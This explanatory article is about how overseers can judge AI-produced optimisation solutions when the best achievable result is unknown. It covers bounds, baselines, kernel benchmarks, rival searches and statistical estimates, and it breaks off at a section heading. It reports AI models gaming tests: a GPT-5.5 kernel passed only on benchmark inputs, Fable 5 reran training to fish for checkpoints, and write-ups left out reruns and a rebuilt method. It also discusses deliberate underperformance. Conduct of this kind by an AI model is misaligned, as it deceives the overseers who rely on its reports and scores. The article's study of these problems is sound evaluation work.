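# Judging AI-produced solutions when the achievable optimum is unknown

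## The problem: no one knows how good the best solution is

Optimisation is the search for the best way to do something under a set of rules, such as finding the cheapest delivery plan, the fullest way to pack a container, or the fastest program for a given chip. Companies and researchers now give many of these searches to AI systems. For most problems of practical size, nobody knows the best achievable result, even after the search, so the person who receives an answer can't compare it with the best one.

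Suppose an AI system returns a plan for a day's deliveries that costs 1,000 euros. The manager can check in minutes that every parcel has a van, no van carries too much, and no driver works too long, but can't tell from the plan whether a cheaper one exists. If the cheapest possible plan costs 990 euros, the AI's plan is close to the best. If it costs 600, the company will waste 400 euros a day by using the AI's plan.

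FM Logistic, a logistics company, faced much the same problem at a warehouse in Poland with over 17,700 picking locations. It improved the routes of its electric trucks with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and scores each version. *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026), written for the two companies, reports that routing became 10.4% more efficient than under the previous best program, saving more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. It doesn't estimate how short the routes could have been, so readers can't tell whether the remaining room for improvement is 1% or 30%.

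### The terms, and where the optimum lies

The *objective* is the number to minimize or maximize, such as cost for the manager or average distance travelled per pick for FM Logistic. A *feasible solution* obeys every rule of the problem, whether or not it is good. The *optimum* is the best objective value that any feasible solution reaches. Several solutions may reach it.

A *bound* is a value that provably no feasible solution can beat. Mathematicians can often prove one without knowing the optimum, for instance by dropping some of the rules and solving the easier problem that remains. Suppose someone proves that no delivery plan can cost less than 900. The manager can then rule out a plan that costs 600, but one that costs 990 might still exist.

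The *gap* is the distance between the solution's value and the bound, here 100 euros. It is the sum of the *shortfall* and the *slack*. The shortfall is the distance from the solution to the optimum, which is what the manager wants to know. The slack is the distance from the optimum to the bound, and a weaker bound makes it larger regardless of how good the plan is.

gap = shortfall + slack

1,000 − 900 = (1,000 − optimum) + (optimum − 900)

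The optimum cancels on the right-hand side, so anyone can compute the gap without knowing the optimum. For the same reason, no one can tell from the gap alone how much of it is shortfall and how much is slack. If the optimum is 990, the shortfall is 10 and the slack is 90; if it is 910, the shortfall is 90 and the slack is 10. Since neither part can be negative, the manager can be sure only that the shortfall is at most 100.

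In a minimisation problem, the optimum lies between the bound (900) and the solution (1,000), or equals one of them. Gurobi, a commercial program that solves such problems, prints both values as it works, and Gurobi's *MIP Logging* describes the optimum as always lying between the two. In a maximisation problem, the bound is above the solution. For example, a van may hold goods worth 800 when no load can be worth more than 900. The shortfall is then the optimum minus 800, and the slack is 900 minus the optimum.

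Solver users call both ends of the range "bounds", which causes some confusion. In *Calculation of upper bound, lower bound and gap*, Antomarchi (2019) asked on a Gurobi forum how to read the two figures in a maximisation problem. Robert Luce replied that the lower figure is the value of the best solution found so far. The upper figure comes from a *relaxation*, an easier version of the problem with some rules dropped. Only the upper figure is a bound in the sense defined above.

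The percentage gap also depends on what it is divided by. Dividing the manager's gap by the bound gives 100/900, or 11.1%, while the formula in Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* divides by the solution's value and gives 10%. With a bound of 600, the two conventions give 66.7% and 40%. *What is the MIPGap* warns that the solver sometimes finds the optimum early, while the reported gap is still 40%, and spends the rest of the run proving that nothing better exists. The entire gap then comes from the loose bound. A manager who has only the bound of 600 can't tell how close the solution is to the optimum, which could be 600, 990 or 1,000.

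Published work contains this kind of slack. *Integrated packing, placement, scheduling, and routing of personalized production* (2026), a study of automated drug manufacture, compares the total time of each schedule with a lower bound that ignores some of the constraints. In one case the schedule takes 4,173 time units and the bound is 3,804, a gap of 369. The researchers point out that their schedules must be closer to the optimum than such gaps suggest, but ignoring constraints guarantees only that the optimum is no lower than the bound. The schedule is therefore at most 369 units longer than the optimum.

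A bound can also be too weak to be useful. *Staggered Routing in Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (2024) studies how to shift the trips of self-driving taxis to reduce congestion, and reports gaps of up to 100%. If the bound on total delay is zero, dividing the gap by the solution's value gives 100% for every plan, good or bad. The researchers call the percentage uninformative for this problem and argue that their plans are good because they cut delay a great deal compared with uncontrolled traffic. That comparison shows how much delay the method removed but not how much more it could have removed, and the bound is too weak to prove that the remainder is small.

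### Why it is easier to refute "this is the best" than to confirm it

A single cheaper plan refutes the claim that 1,000 is the lowest possible cost. If a rival produces a plan for 985, the manager only has to add up its cost and check it against the rules. Confirming the claim is much harder because it covers every feasible plan, including those nobody has examined, so even a hundred rivals failing to beat 1,000 would not prove it.

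The difference in effort can be very large. The *travelling salesman problem* is to find the shortest round trip through a list of places. In December 2024 William Cook of the University of Waterloo sent Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University the walking times between 81,998 bars in South Korea. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Helsgaun had a tour of 15,399,990 seconds within an hour and one of 15,386,177 seconds the next day. Proving that no tour is shorter brought the whole computation to three months and roughly 44 years of processor time. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* states that no reordering of the stops would save even one second. Helsgaun had therefore held an optimal tour since the second day, but nobody could be certain of it for the next couple of months. The proof also showed that the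 tour from the first hour was 13,813 seconds too long, a little under 0.1%.

The number of possible tours is about 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes. Instead of checking them one at a time, the proof used a lower bound that applies to every tour's length and raised it until it equaled the length of the best tour found. The method goes back to 1954, when Dantzig and colleagues solved a problem with 49 American cities. According to Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, Dantzig's team printed the tour in one figure and the proof that it was optimal in the next.

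Whether a manageable proof always exists is an open question, and complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives a precise form to it. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Is there a plan that costs less than 1,000?" belongs to NP, because the cheaper plan is itself the proof. *coNP* is the class in which every "no" has such a proof. "Is this plan optimal?" belongs to coNP, since a cheaper plan proves that the answer is no. A "yes" has no such obvious witness. ("Short" and "quickly" mean that the length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

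The hardest problems in NP are called *NP-complete*, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1977) proved in *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem* that deciding whether a given tour can be improved is NP-complete. For example, suppose a route along existing roads visits each of 100 towns once, but no road joins the last town to the first. Deciding whether the roads allow a round trip that visits each town once is NP-complete, even when this route is known. Suppose also that the distance between two towns is 1 if a road joins them and 2 if not. Closing the known route then gives a tour of length 99 + 2 = 101, while a round trip using only roads would have length 100. The tour can therefore be improved exactly when such a round trip exists, so a fast method for recognising an optimal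 tour would also answer the question about roads quickly.

Settling for "nearly optimal" does not help in general. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz fix any tolerance, say 5%, and increase the length assigned to a missing road, in this example to 7. The known tour then has length 106. If the round trip exists, the tour is 6% above the optimum and therefore outside the tolerance. If it does not, every tour needs at least one missing road, so 106 is already the optimum. This construction requires freely chosen distances. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz note that where a direct trip is never longer than a detour, fast methods produce tours guaranteed to be at most 50% longer than the optimum. That guarantee may be useful to a delivery company, but it is too loose to show whether a tour is within 5% of the optimum.

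The result also means that "is this tour optimal?" is one of the hardest questions in coNP. *Minimal TSP Tour is coNP-Complete* (De Biasi, 2014) gives another proof. If every optimal tour had a short proof of its optimality, every question in coNP would have short proofs for "yes" as well as "no", and NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists think they differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Lance Fortnow describes that question as still open in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a Computational Complexity post of 3 December 2026.

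The difficulty comes largely from all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether a van visits a street. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2017) explain in *Verifying Integer Programming Results* that *linear programs*, in which the rules are linear and quantities may be fractional, always have a compact proof of optimality. When some quantities must be whole numbers, they write, small proofs "may not even exist".

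All of this concerns the worst case. Fortnow remarks that P and NP could well differ while existing solvers work fine on the problems people care about, and the Korean tour is a large example that was proved optimal. But given the theory, an overseer can't expect always to get a short proof of optimality. An AI system that returns an excellent plan without a proof isn't suspicious for that reason alone, since a short one may not exist.

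### Three reasons for stopping short

The first possible reason for a shortfall is that the system lacks the method, knowledge or computing time to do better. *OPT-BENCH* (2026), a test of how well language models improve their own solutions, found that the models improve on their first drafts but rarely reach the optima that human experts find. In one task, which was to find a round trip through a network, the models often discarded an attempt and started again when a person would have repaired the one broken link.

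In *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied searches in which a language model proposes solutions, receives scores and tries again. The tasks included designing molecules and writing fast programs for graphics processors. In 78.3% of 161 runs, the search ended well short of a known better solution and had also either narrowed to a few design ideas or stopped improving with much of its budget unused. Telling the model the idea behind the better solution helped some runs but not others, so not knowing the idea did not explain every failure.

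A system may also stop at a solution it could improve because it mistakenly believes nothing better exists, perhaps after treating a limit on one method as a limit on all methods. The remaining possibility is deliberate underperformance, in which a system that could produce a better solution returns a worse one on purpose.

We can't tell from the gap which of these reasons applies. If three AI systems, each falling short for a different reason, all return a plan that costs 1,000 euros when the bound is 900, the gap is 100 every time, because it is only the plan's cost minus the bound. It would also be 100 for a fourth system that had found the optimum but faced a weak bound. A large gap is therefore not evidence of bad faith or, by itself, even of a shortfall. A small gap is more useful because it limits the possible loss, whatever the reason. If the bound is 990, inability, error and intent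 together have cost the company at most 10 euros on this plan.

### Narrowing the range from both sides

At first, the manager knows only that the optimum lies between 900 and 1,000 euros. A better solution lowers the top of that range. If a rival finds a plan for 960, the AI's plan had a shortfall of at least 40. The manager can also raise the bottom of the range with a better bound. If a mathematician proves that no plan can cost less than 950, the shortfall is at most 50. With both results, the manager knows that the AI's plan costs between 40 and 50 euros more than the optimum, although the optimum itself is still unknown.

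The best known solution and the bound on the optimum can improve at different rates. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* tracks a travelling salesman problem with 1,904,711 places around the globe, whose shortest tour is unknown. The best lower bound on its length, 7,512,218,268 metres, dates from June 2007, when the record tour was about 5,067 kilometres longer. Better tours have since shortened the record by about 1,530 kilometres, so at least that much of the 2007 gap was due to the tour being longer than necessary. The latest improvement, by Yuichi Nagata in October 2025, was 44 metres. The remaining gap is about 3,538 kilometres, or 0.047% of the bound, and finding out how much of it is due to the bound being too low would require a shorter tour or a higher bound.

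## Comparing a solution with baselines, records and rival searches

Most reports on AI-produced solutions give an improvement over a *baseline*, an existing solution used for comparison. FM Logistic's 10.4% is one example. For programs, the usual measure is the *speedup*, the baseline's run time divided by the new program's. If the old program takes 30 milliseconds and the new one takes 10, the speedup is 3.

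How good that is depends on the optimum. If the fastest possible program takes 9 milliseconds, the new one has saved 20 of the 21 milliseconds that anyone could have saved, and the work is nearly finished. If the fastest possible program takes 1 millisecond, the new one could still become ten times faster. The two cases look like this:

largest possible speedup = speedup achieved × speedup still available

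30/9 = 30/10 × 10/9

30/1 = 30/10 × 10/1

Developers publish the speedup achieved, which is 3 in both cases. An overseer wants to know the speedup still available, which doesn't depend on the baseline's 30 milliseconds.

### How the baseline changes the score

A *kernel* is a small program that runs one computation on a graphics processor (GPU). Researchers often have language models write kernels and then time them against PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for a contest but used two baselines: a plain PyTorch version of each computation and a kernel from FlashInfer, a specialised library for running language models. An AI agent searching alone produced some of the new kernels, and agents steered by engineers produced others.

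| New kernel | Run time (ms) | Speedup over PyTorch | Speedup over FlashInfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated Delta Net decoding, steered agents | 0.0062 | 7,970 | 1.12 |
| Mixture-of-experts layer, agent alone | 1.743 | 10.48 | 0.27 |
| Gated Delta Net prefill, agent alone | 0.689 | 1,591 | 1.03 |
| Gated Delta Net prefill, steered agents | 0.052 | 21,078 | 13.70 |

Both kernels run parts of modern language models. The decoding kernel is almost 8,000 times as fast as the PyTorch version but only 1.12 times as fast as FlashInfer's. The mixture-of-experts kernel is more than ten times as fast as the PyTorch version but takes nearly four times as long as FlashInfer's. A company already using FlashInfer would slow its service down by switching to this mixture-of-experts kernel.

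PyTorch offers more than one baseline. By default, it runs each operation separately (eager mode), while torch.compile first merges operations where it can. *EGG* (2026), which presents a system of agents for writing kernels, reports average speedups of 2.13 over eager mode and 1.60 over torch.compile for the same kernels.

### KernelBench and the stricter tests that followed

Many claims about AI-written kernels are based on *KernelBench*, a set of 250 problems from Stanford University's Scaling Intelligence Lab. The problems comprise 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete neural networks. A model receives a PyTorch program and writes kernels to replace its operations. In the original version, a solution counts as correct if its output matches PyTorch's on five sets of random inputs, and speedup is calculated only for correct solutions.

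Some of the largest early speedups came from waste in the baseline. One problem is to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, whose entries are all zero except those on the diagonal. The PyTorch version builds the diagonal matrix, zeros included, and does a full multiplication. Several models wrote kernels that multiply each row by its corresponding diagonal entry, and these ran more than 12 times faster. The improvement is real, but its size mostly reflects how much unnecessary work the PyTorch version did.

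The average speedup also depends on which mean researchers use. Suppose one kernel is 100 times as fast as its baseline and another is half as fast. The arithmetic mean is about 50. The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, is about 7. *LLM4LLM* (2026) reports an arithmetic mean of 22.2 and a geometric mean of 2.7 for one system's kernels on the chains of operations. A few very large speedups account for most of the difference.

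Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined in *KernelBench-Verified* how much of the reported progress would remain under a stronger baseline and stricter tests. In May 2026 they gave the problems to seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model made five separate attempts at every problem, with no feedback, and the researchers kept the fastest correct one. They ran the programs on Nvidia H200 GPUs. They dropped three problems whose PyTorch programs do a lot of arithmetic but always output zero, because a program that returns zeros immediately is correct and 30 to 200 times faster.

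Changing a single setting made KernelBench's baseline stronger. Recent Nvidia chips contain Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply blocks of numbers much faster than the chip's ordinary circuits. The old baseline did not use them to multiply standard 32-bit numbers, although any PyTorch user can turn them on with one line of code and a negligible loss of accuracy. A model could therefore get a large speedup on matrix multiplication just by calling Nvidia's library with the setting on.

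KernelBench normally uses random numbers between 0 and 1 as inputs. For the stricter tests, the researchers added hidden cases in which they multiplied these numbers by 3, 0.01 and −1. The negative numbers exposed a faulty kernel that GPT-5.5 had written for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Whenever the input had exactly the dimensions used in the benchmark, the kernel returned it unchanged, which is correct only if the input contains no negative numbers. This kernel had a speedup of 374 under the standard tests.

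With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speedup (a geometric mean) fell from 1.43 to 0.88, and the other six models did worse. At 0.88, GPT-5.5's kernels take about 14% longer than PyTorch on average, though they were still faster on 53% of the problems.

The new baseline and the hidden tests lower the average speedup for different reasons. A stronger baseline lowers a kernel's score even though the kernel's speed and distance from the optimum haven't changed. A hidden test removes a kernel that gives wrong answers and so was never a feasible solution. On the chains of operations, the baseline alone cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then cut it to 0.85. On the single operations, many of which involve no matrix multiplication, the hidden tests cut it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the baseline then cut it to 0.90.

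The researchers also counted the problems on which each change mattered. The baseline mattered if at least one model lost half its speedup or more, and the tests mattered if at least one model's previously correct kernel failed. The baseline alone affected 21.2% of the 250 problems, the tests alone 11.6%, and both 2.4%. Two language models and then people reviewed the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch and found four more that exploited the test inputs, which the hidden tests had missed.

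The figure of 0.88 depends on its baseline as much as 1.43 did. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 on the chains of operations. They explain that matrix multiplication takes half as long in this format, so merging the other steps saves a larger share of the total time. They expect that torch.compile would have been a harder baseline to beat on chains and complete networks, and that models would have done better with feedback and several rounds of revision. Speed figures also leave out memory use, and 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels needed more peak memory than PyTorch did.

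*KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark, had similar results. It compared five AI methods on 176 tasks and found that 46.6% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch in eager mode. The median speedup was 1.0008, so the typical correct kernel was about as fast as PyTorch. The share of correct kernels slower than PyTorch varied with the hardware, from 18% on Nvidia's A100 GPU to 76% on its L20, even though the researchers timed PyTorch afresh on each machine. In the worst case, the speedup was 21 times as high on one GPU as on another.

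Averages over correct kernels can also mislead when the set of correct kernels changes. As GEAK, one of the five methods, revised its kernels over several rounds, the share of tasks it solved correctly rose from 18.2% to 30.7%, but its average speedup fell from 1.58 to 1.44. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to the newly corrected kernels, which were slower than the others and had been excluded from the average while they were incorrect.

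A kernel that matches PyTorch may be far from the optimum, or it may be close if PyTorch is calling a library that Nvidia has heavily optimised. A stronger baseline makes the comparison more useful to someone choosing between programs, but it doesn't show which is true. SOL-ExecBench, a later benchmark, uses hardware limits to tell these cases apart.

### Hidden human solutions

Evaluators can also compare an AI system's result with an excellent human solution that the system has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. They were asked to invent a method of *post-training*, the further training that a language model gets after its initial training, that would beat a strong existing method. Human researchers had already done this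 with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, but neither AI model had seen the SDPO paper.

Epoch AI expressed each result as a share of SDPO's gain over the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline scores 50 points, SDPO scores 60, and the AI's method scores 51.5. The AI's gain is 1.5 points out of SDPO's 10, or 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol's actual share was also 15%, after an adjustment for the extra time its method added to training. A more generous assessment gave 35%. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

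Comparing the AI's method with SDPO gives a minimum for the shortfall, because SDPO exists and works. In the invented example, the AI's method is at least 8.5 points below the optimum. The shortfall may be much larger, since nobody knows how good post-training can get and SDPO may be far from the best method.

The measurement is also accurate only if the score for the AI's own method isn't inflated. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better through random variation. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Epoch AI found the reruns by checking the work and excluded the resulting gains.

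Before Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, though it did not match the original result. It had searched the starting code for the name "SDPO" but didn't mention the method in its account of the work.

SDPO remains a valid yardstick for Astra's method, because its result is still attainable. But Astra's score no longer measures how close the model can get on a problem whose solution wasn't in its training data. Overseers need this information because a company with a new scheduling problem has no published solution for the model to draw on. A hidden solution therefore loses much of its value once it enters the training data, and evaluators have to keep finding new ones.

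A public reference result can help show how large an improvement over a baseline is. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* covers PostTrainBench, a test in which AI agents post-train other language models. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, about three times the baseline. The human teams that post-trained the same models at their own laboratories reached 51.1%. The agent therefore gained 15.7 points, or 36% of the 43.6 points that the human teams gained. If those teams used more computing power, however, their result doesn't show what an agent could have achieved with the computing power it had.

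### Records and rival searches

When no hidden solution is available, an overseer can have a rival search for a better solution than the AI's. The rival may be another AI system, a conventional optimisation program, a team of engineers, or the entrants in a public contest.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model to a fixed level of quality in the least time. Since May 2024, contestants have set 77 records and reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. The contest rewards any improvement, so contestants don't need to know how much further the time could fall. Each record was the best known result when it was set, but later records showed that all except the latest were slower than necessary, and that the 45-minute run took at least 32 times as long as it needed to.

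Careful work by an expert can leave room for improvement too. The same article describes an AI agent that worked for about two days on training code that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had already tuned by hand. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together improved training time by about 11%. TTT-Discover, an AI method, improved a kernel used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, by more than 15% over the best human versions.

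When two separate efforts produce solutions of almost the same speed, the agreement can wrongly suggest that both are near the limit. This happened with the contest kernels of Shui and colleagues. For the prefill computation, the kernel from the agent working alone was 1.03 times as fast as FlashInfer's. The search with human steering found a kernel 13 times faster by replacing the main algorithm, so at least 0.637 of the 0.689 milliseconds that the lone agent's kernel takes are shortfall.

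If a rival finds a better feasible solution, the original falls short of the optimum by at least the difference between the two, as with the rival delivery plan for 960 euros. It doesn't matter who found the better solution or how. But if a rival submitted a kernel like GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut, it would appear to prove a shortfall that might not exist, so someone has to test the rival's solution as strictly as the original.

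A rival's failure to find a better solution is at most evidence about the shortfall, and that evidence is stronger the more likely the rival was to find a better solution if one existed. Suppose each of ten rivals has a 30% chance of finding an existing improvement. If they search independently, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so their failure would be fairly strong evidence that no improvement exists. If they all search in the same way and succeed or fail together, the probability is 70%, and ten failures are no more informative than one. In practice, nobody knows each rival's chance of success or how independent the rivals are.

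AI rivals may not be very independent of one another. Two of the five methods in Wang and colleagues' comparison, GEAK and KernelAgent, used the same DeepSeek model. GEAK and Claude wrote nearly identical kernels for one simple task, and all five methods failed on 72% of the tasks that merge several operations. The type of task explained nearly three times as much of the variation in correctness as the choice of method did. These patterns don't prove that the methods share a blind spot, because a simple task may have one obvious good answer and some tasks are hard for everyone. But models that learned from much the same code may well overlook the same ideas. And if a model is deliberately holding back, a second copy of it may do the same.

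A rival search that uses a different method is therefore more useful than another copy of the same search. When their agents stopped improving, Shui and colleagues switched between GPT and Claude models, supplied reference kernels, or changed the programming language. Conventional solvers have also beaten some of AlphaEvolve's solutions, as a later section describes.

If a record has stood only because few people tried to beat it, its survival is hardly evidence that it is close to the optimum. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes an attempt to have AI models beat the record for training an image classifier to 94% accuracy on a single GPU. The researchers chose this record partly because people had put some effort into it, but not an extreme amount.

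### Where comparison is all there is

Mathematicians can prove bounds for delivery routes, and hardware limits how fast a kernel can run, but nobody has a comparable bound for most research methods. A proof that no post-training method can beat SDPO by more than a certain amount would have to cover every method anyone might invent, and researchers usually find out how well a method works only by trying it. They can compare it with older methods, hidden human work and the results of rival searches, but its distance from the optimum has no known upper limit.

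In more open-ended research, even comparing solutions is difficult. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that success in such work often isn't immediately clear or verifiable, which is why tests of AI agents have concentrated on narrow tasks with measurable results. To go beyond such tasks, its researchers worked with the people who wrote two unpublished AI papers and already knew the problems well.

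In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. The leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. This score measures how much of Epoch AI's standard the work met, so even a design that scored 100% could be well short of the best possible, and no one has a way to calculate by how much.

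## Repeated runs, plateaus and test problems with known answers

An overseer with no rival solution can let the AI system keep searching and watch whether its results improve. Eventually the improvements become small and rare, and a plot of the best value found against time or money becomes nearly flat. This flat stretch, called a *plateau*, is easy to mistake for a sign that the search has reached the optimum.

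### What a plateau shows

Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, logged the cost and result of every step of such a search. The problem is to place a given number of non-overlapping circles, of any sizes, in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Packomania, a website that Eckard Specht has run since 1998, lists the best known packings.

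Sander chose twelve versions of the problem, with 26 to 114 circles. In each round, Claude Fable 5.1 received the best packing program so far, its scores and a list of ideas already tried, and wrote a complete new program. A separate checker tested every packing, and the system adopted the new program only if the total score rose. The search ran overnight on a home computer and beat ten Packomania records by 2.4% to 5.4%. Packomania accepted the new packings.

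| Rounds | Model fees | Sum of radii over the twelve problems, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | $0 | 59.39 |
| 1 to 5 | $4.96 | 59.96 |
| 6 to 9 | $8.98 | 59.97 |
| 10 to 14 | $13.78 | 59.98 |

The first five rounds added 0.57 to the total and the other nine added 0.02, at about 130 times the cost per unit of improvement. Sander therefore proposes stopping the search once four rounds together add less than 0.01. On this run, that rule would have ended the search after round 9, saving half of the $27.72 and giving up 0.006 of the total. Sander checked the rule only on this run.

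Such a rule helps decide when a search is no longer worth continuing. It can't show how far the total of 59.98 is from the optimum, because the log would look the same whether the best possible total were 60 or 65. Ruling out 65 would take a proven bound on packings, which a later section covers.

The old records had also plateaued, but they were not close to the optimum. The starting program, a simple program that tries many random arrangements, beat all ten before the language model had changed anything. Four of the records can be proved too low from Packomania's list alone. The record for 101 circles was 5.1638, but the records for 102, 103, 105 and 106 circles were all lower, with 102 at 5.0552. Adding a tiny circle in a gap turns a packing of 101 circles into one of 102 with a slightly larger sum, so the record for 102 circles was at least 0.1086 below the optimum.

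The level at which a search flattens out depends on its methods. In round 4, Claude switched from random starting arrangements to hexagonal patterns, and the total rose from 59.66 to 59.90. According to Sander, random starts can't reach these patterns. A search confined to random starts could have run for weeks and levelled off without finding them.

A curve can also look flat while the search still has a long way to go. Masuyama, Dan and Umetani (2022), in *Curse of Scale-Freeness*, analysed searches that repeatedly start from a fresh random solution and improve it until no small change helps. They proved that, under standard statistical assumptions, the expected distance between the best result so far and the best result the search can ever reach shrinks roughly as a power of the number of trials:

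expected distance after n trials ≈ constant × n^(−k)

The number k depends on the problem and the search. If k is 1/2, halving the distance takes four times as many trials. A search that is 2% away after 100 trials is then 1% away after 400 and 0.5% away after 1,600. Someone who watches only trials 400 to 500 sees an improvement of about 0.1 percentage points and may conclude that the search has finished, although those trials covered only about a tenth of the remaining distance.

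Masuyama and colleagues also tried six methods on five travelling salesman problems with known optima. Three of the methods started from scratch each time, and three modified the best tour found so far. In both groups, the distance to the optimum shrank no faster than a power law.

### Estimating the optimum from independent runs

The final results of many runs contain more information than a single curve. *A thrust to trust minimum thrust* (2025) describes a procedure for randomised optimisation programs, which may not find the optimum in the time available. The researchers run the same program tens or hundreds of times and first check whether several runs reach the same best value to high precision. Agreement suggests that the program can't do better, but it becomes rarer as the problem grows. They then fit a statistical distribution to the results to estimate how much the best value could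 still improve.

The idea is at least 55 years old. McRoberts (1971), in *A Search Model for Evaluating Combinatorially Explosive Problems*, used it to decide whether a search should continue. Suppose ten independent runs of a delivery planner end at these costs in euros, sorted from best to worst:

1,000, 1,010, 1,015, 1,019, 1,022, 1,026, 1,030, 1,034, 1,038, 1,040

Each run examines a great many plans and keeps the cheapest, so its result is the minimum of a large sample. Rardin and Uzsoy (2001), in *Experimental Evaluation of Heuristic Optimization Algorithms*, explain how a theorem of 1928 by Fisher and Tippett applies here. If the values in the samples can't fall below some number a, the minima of large independent samples approximately follow a *Weibull distribution*, under mild assumptions:

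F(z) = 1 − exp(−((z − a)/b)^c)

F(z) is the probability that a run ends at a cost of z or less. The *location parameter* a is the lowest cost that runs of this kind can reach. The scale b describes how far the results spread above a, and the shape c describes how they cluster within that spread. A statistician chooses the values of a, b and c that best fit the observed results and takes the fitted a as the estimated optimum.

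Computers usually do the fitting, but a simple formula gives a rough value for a:

a ≈ (best × worst − second best²) / (best + worst − 2 × second best)

(1,000 × 1,040 − 1,010²) / (1,000 + 1,040 − 2,020) = 19,900 / 20 = 995

The ten runs therefore suggest an optimum of 995 euros, 5 below the best plan. When z equals a + b, the Weibull formula gives an F of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, whatever the value of c. About 63% of results should therefore be no higher than a + b, so the seventh-lowest of the ten results, 1,030, is an estimate of a + b. Subtracting 995, the estimate of a, gives an estimate of 35 for b.

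Golden and Alt turned such estimates into a range in *Interval estimation of a global optimum for large combinatorial problems* (1979). A single run ends above a + b with probability 1/e, so ten independent runs all do so with probability 1/e^10, or about 1 in 22,000. Otherwise, the best result is at most a + b, so a is at least the best result minus b. The optimum should then lie between 965 and 1,000 euros with 99.995% confidence. *The Multi-commodity Capacitated Multi-facility Weber Problem* (Akyüz, Öncan and Altınel, 2009) gives the range in this form. Rardin and Uzsoy instead subtract b from the estimated optimum, which gives a lower end of 960 euros.

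The very high confidence depends on treating b as known, although b is itself estimated from ten numbers. The estimate of a is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If the second-best plan had cost 1,015 instead of 1,010, the formula would have given 977.50. If it had cost more than 1,020, which is halfway between the best and the worst, the formula would have put the estimated optimum above 1,000. That is impossible because a plan costing 1,000 already exists.

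Tests of the method on problems with known optima have had mixed results. Derigs (1985), in *Using Confidence Limits for the Global Optimum in Combinatorial Optimization*, tried it on travelling salesman problems and on quadratic assignment, a problem of matching facilities to sites, and judged it highly useful for quadratic assignment. By contrast, Rardin and Uzsoy call the quadratic assignment results from the same experiments somewhat less satisfactory than those for the travelling salesman problems, where the ranges always contained the true optimum.

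Rardin and Uzsoy tested the technique on 240 problems of scheduling jobs on one machine to minimize the worst delay. Many estimates were close to the best known schedule, but many others were certainly wrong, because they were worse than a schedule the researchers already had. The researchers suspect that ties partly explain the errors, since many schedules have exactly the same worst delay and the theorem requires a continuous range of values. Another possible reason is that the estimates came from repeated runs of one simple search and may have reflected only the best that search could reach. Its schedules were on average 13.6% worse than the best from all five methods in the experiment. Rardin and Uzsoy call the technique "promising work in progress".

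Later researchers have not settled the matter. Giddings's Purdue dissertation, *A unified approach to statistical quality assessment in heuristic combinatorial optimization*, notes that the field had many such methods but no common framework for comparing them, and develops a probability model to provide one. Masuyama and colleagues report that *Can the global optimum of a combinatorial optimization problem be reliably estimated* (Velasco, Guerrero and Hospitaler, 2022) questions the reliability of these estimates. Carling and Meng (2015) are more favourable in *Confidence in heuristic solutions?*. On 40 facility-location problems with known optima, they found the statistical ranges reliable as long as the sampled solutions were close to the optimum, which an overseer can't check without knowing the optimum.

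Akyüz and colleagues faced this difficulty with 30 location problems whose optima were unknown. They ran two search methods 20,000 times each and used the best of the 40,000 results as a stand-in for the optimum. Nearly all their ranges contained this value, but this check could not detect any better solutions that both methods missed. The ranges were also wide, with an average width between 22% and 31% of the lower end, depending on the combination of search and sampling method.

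### How dependence and blind spots break the estimate

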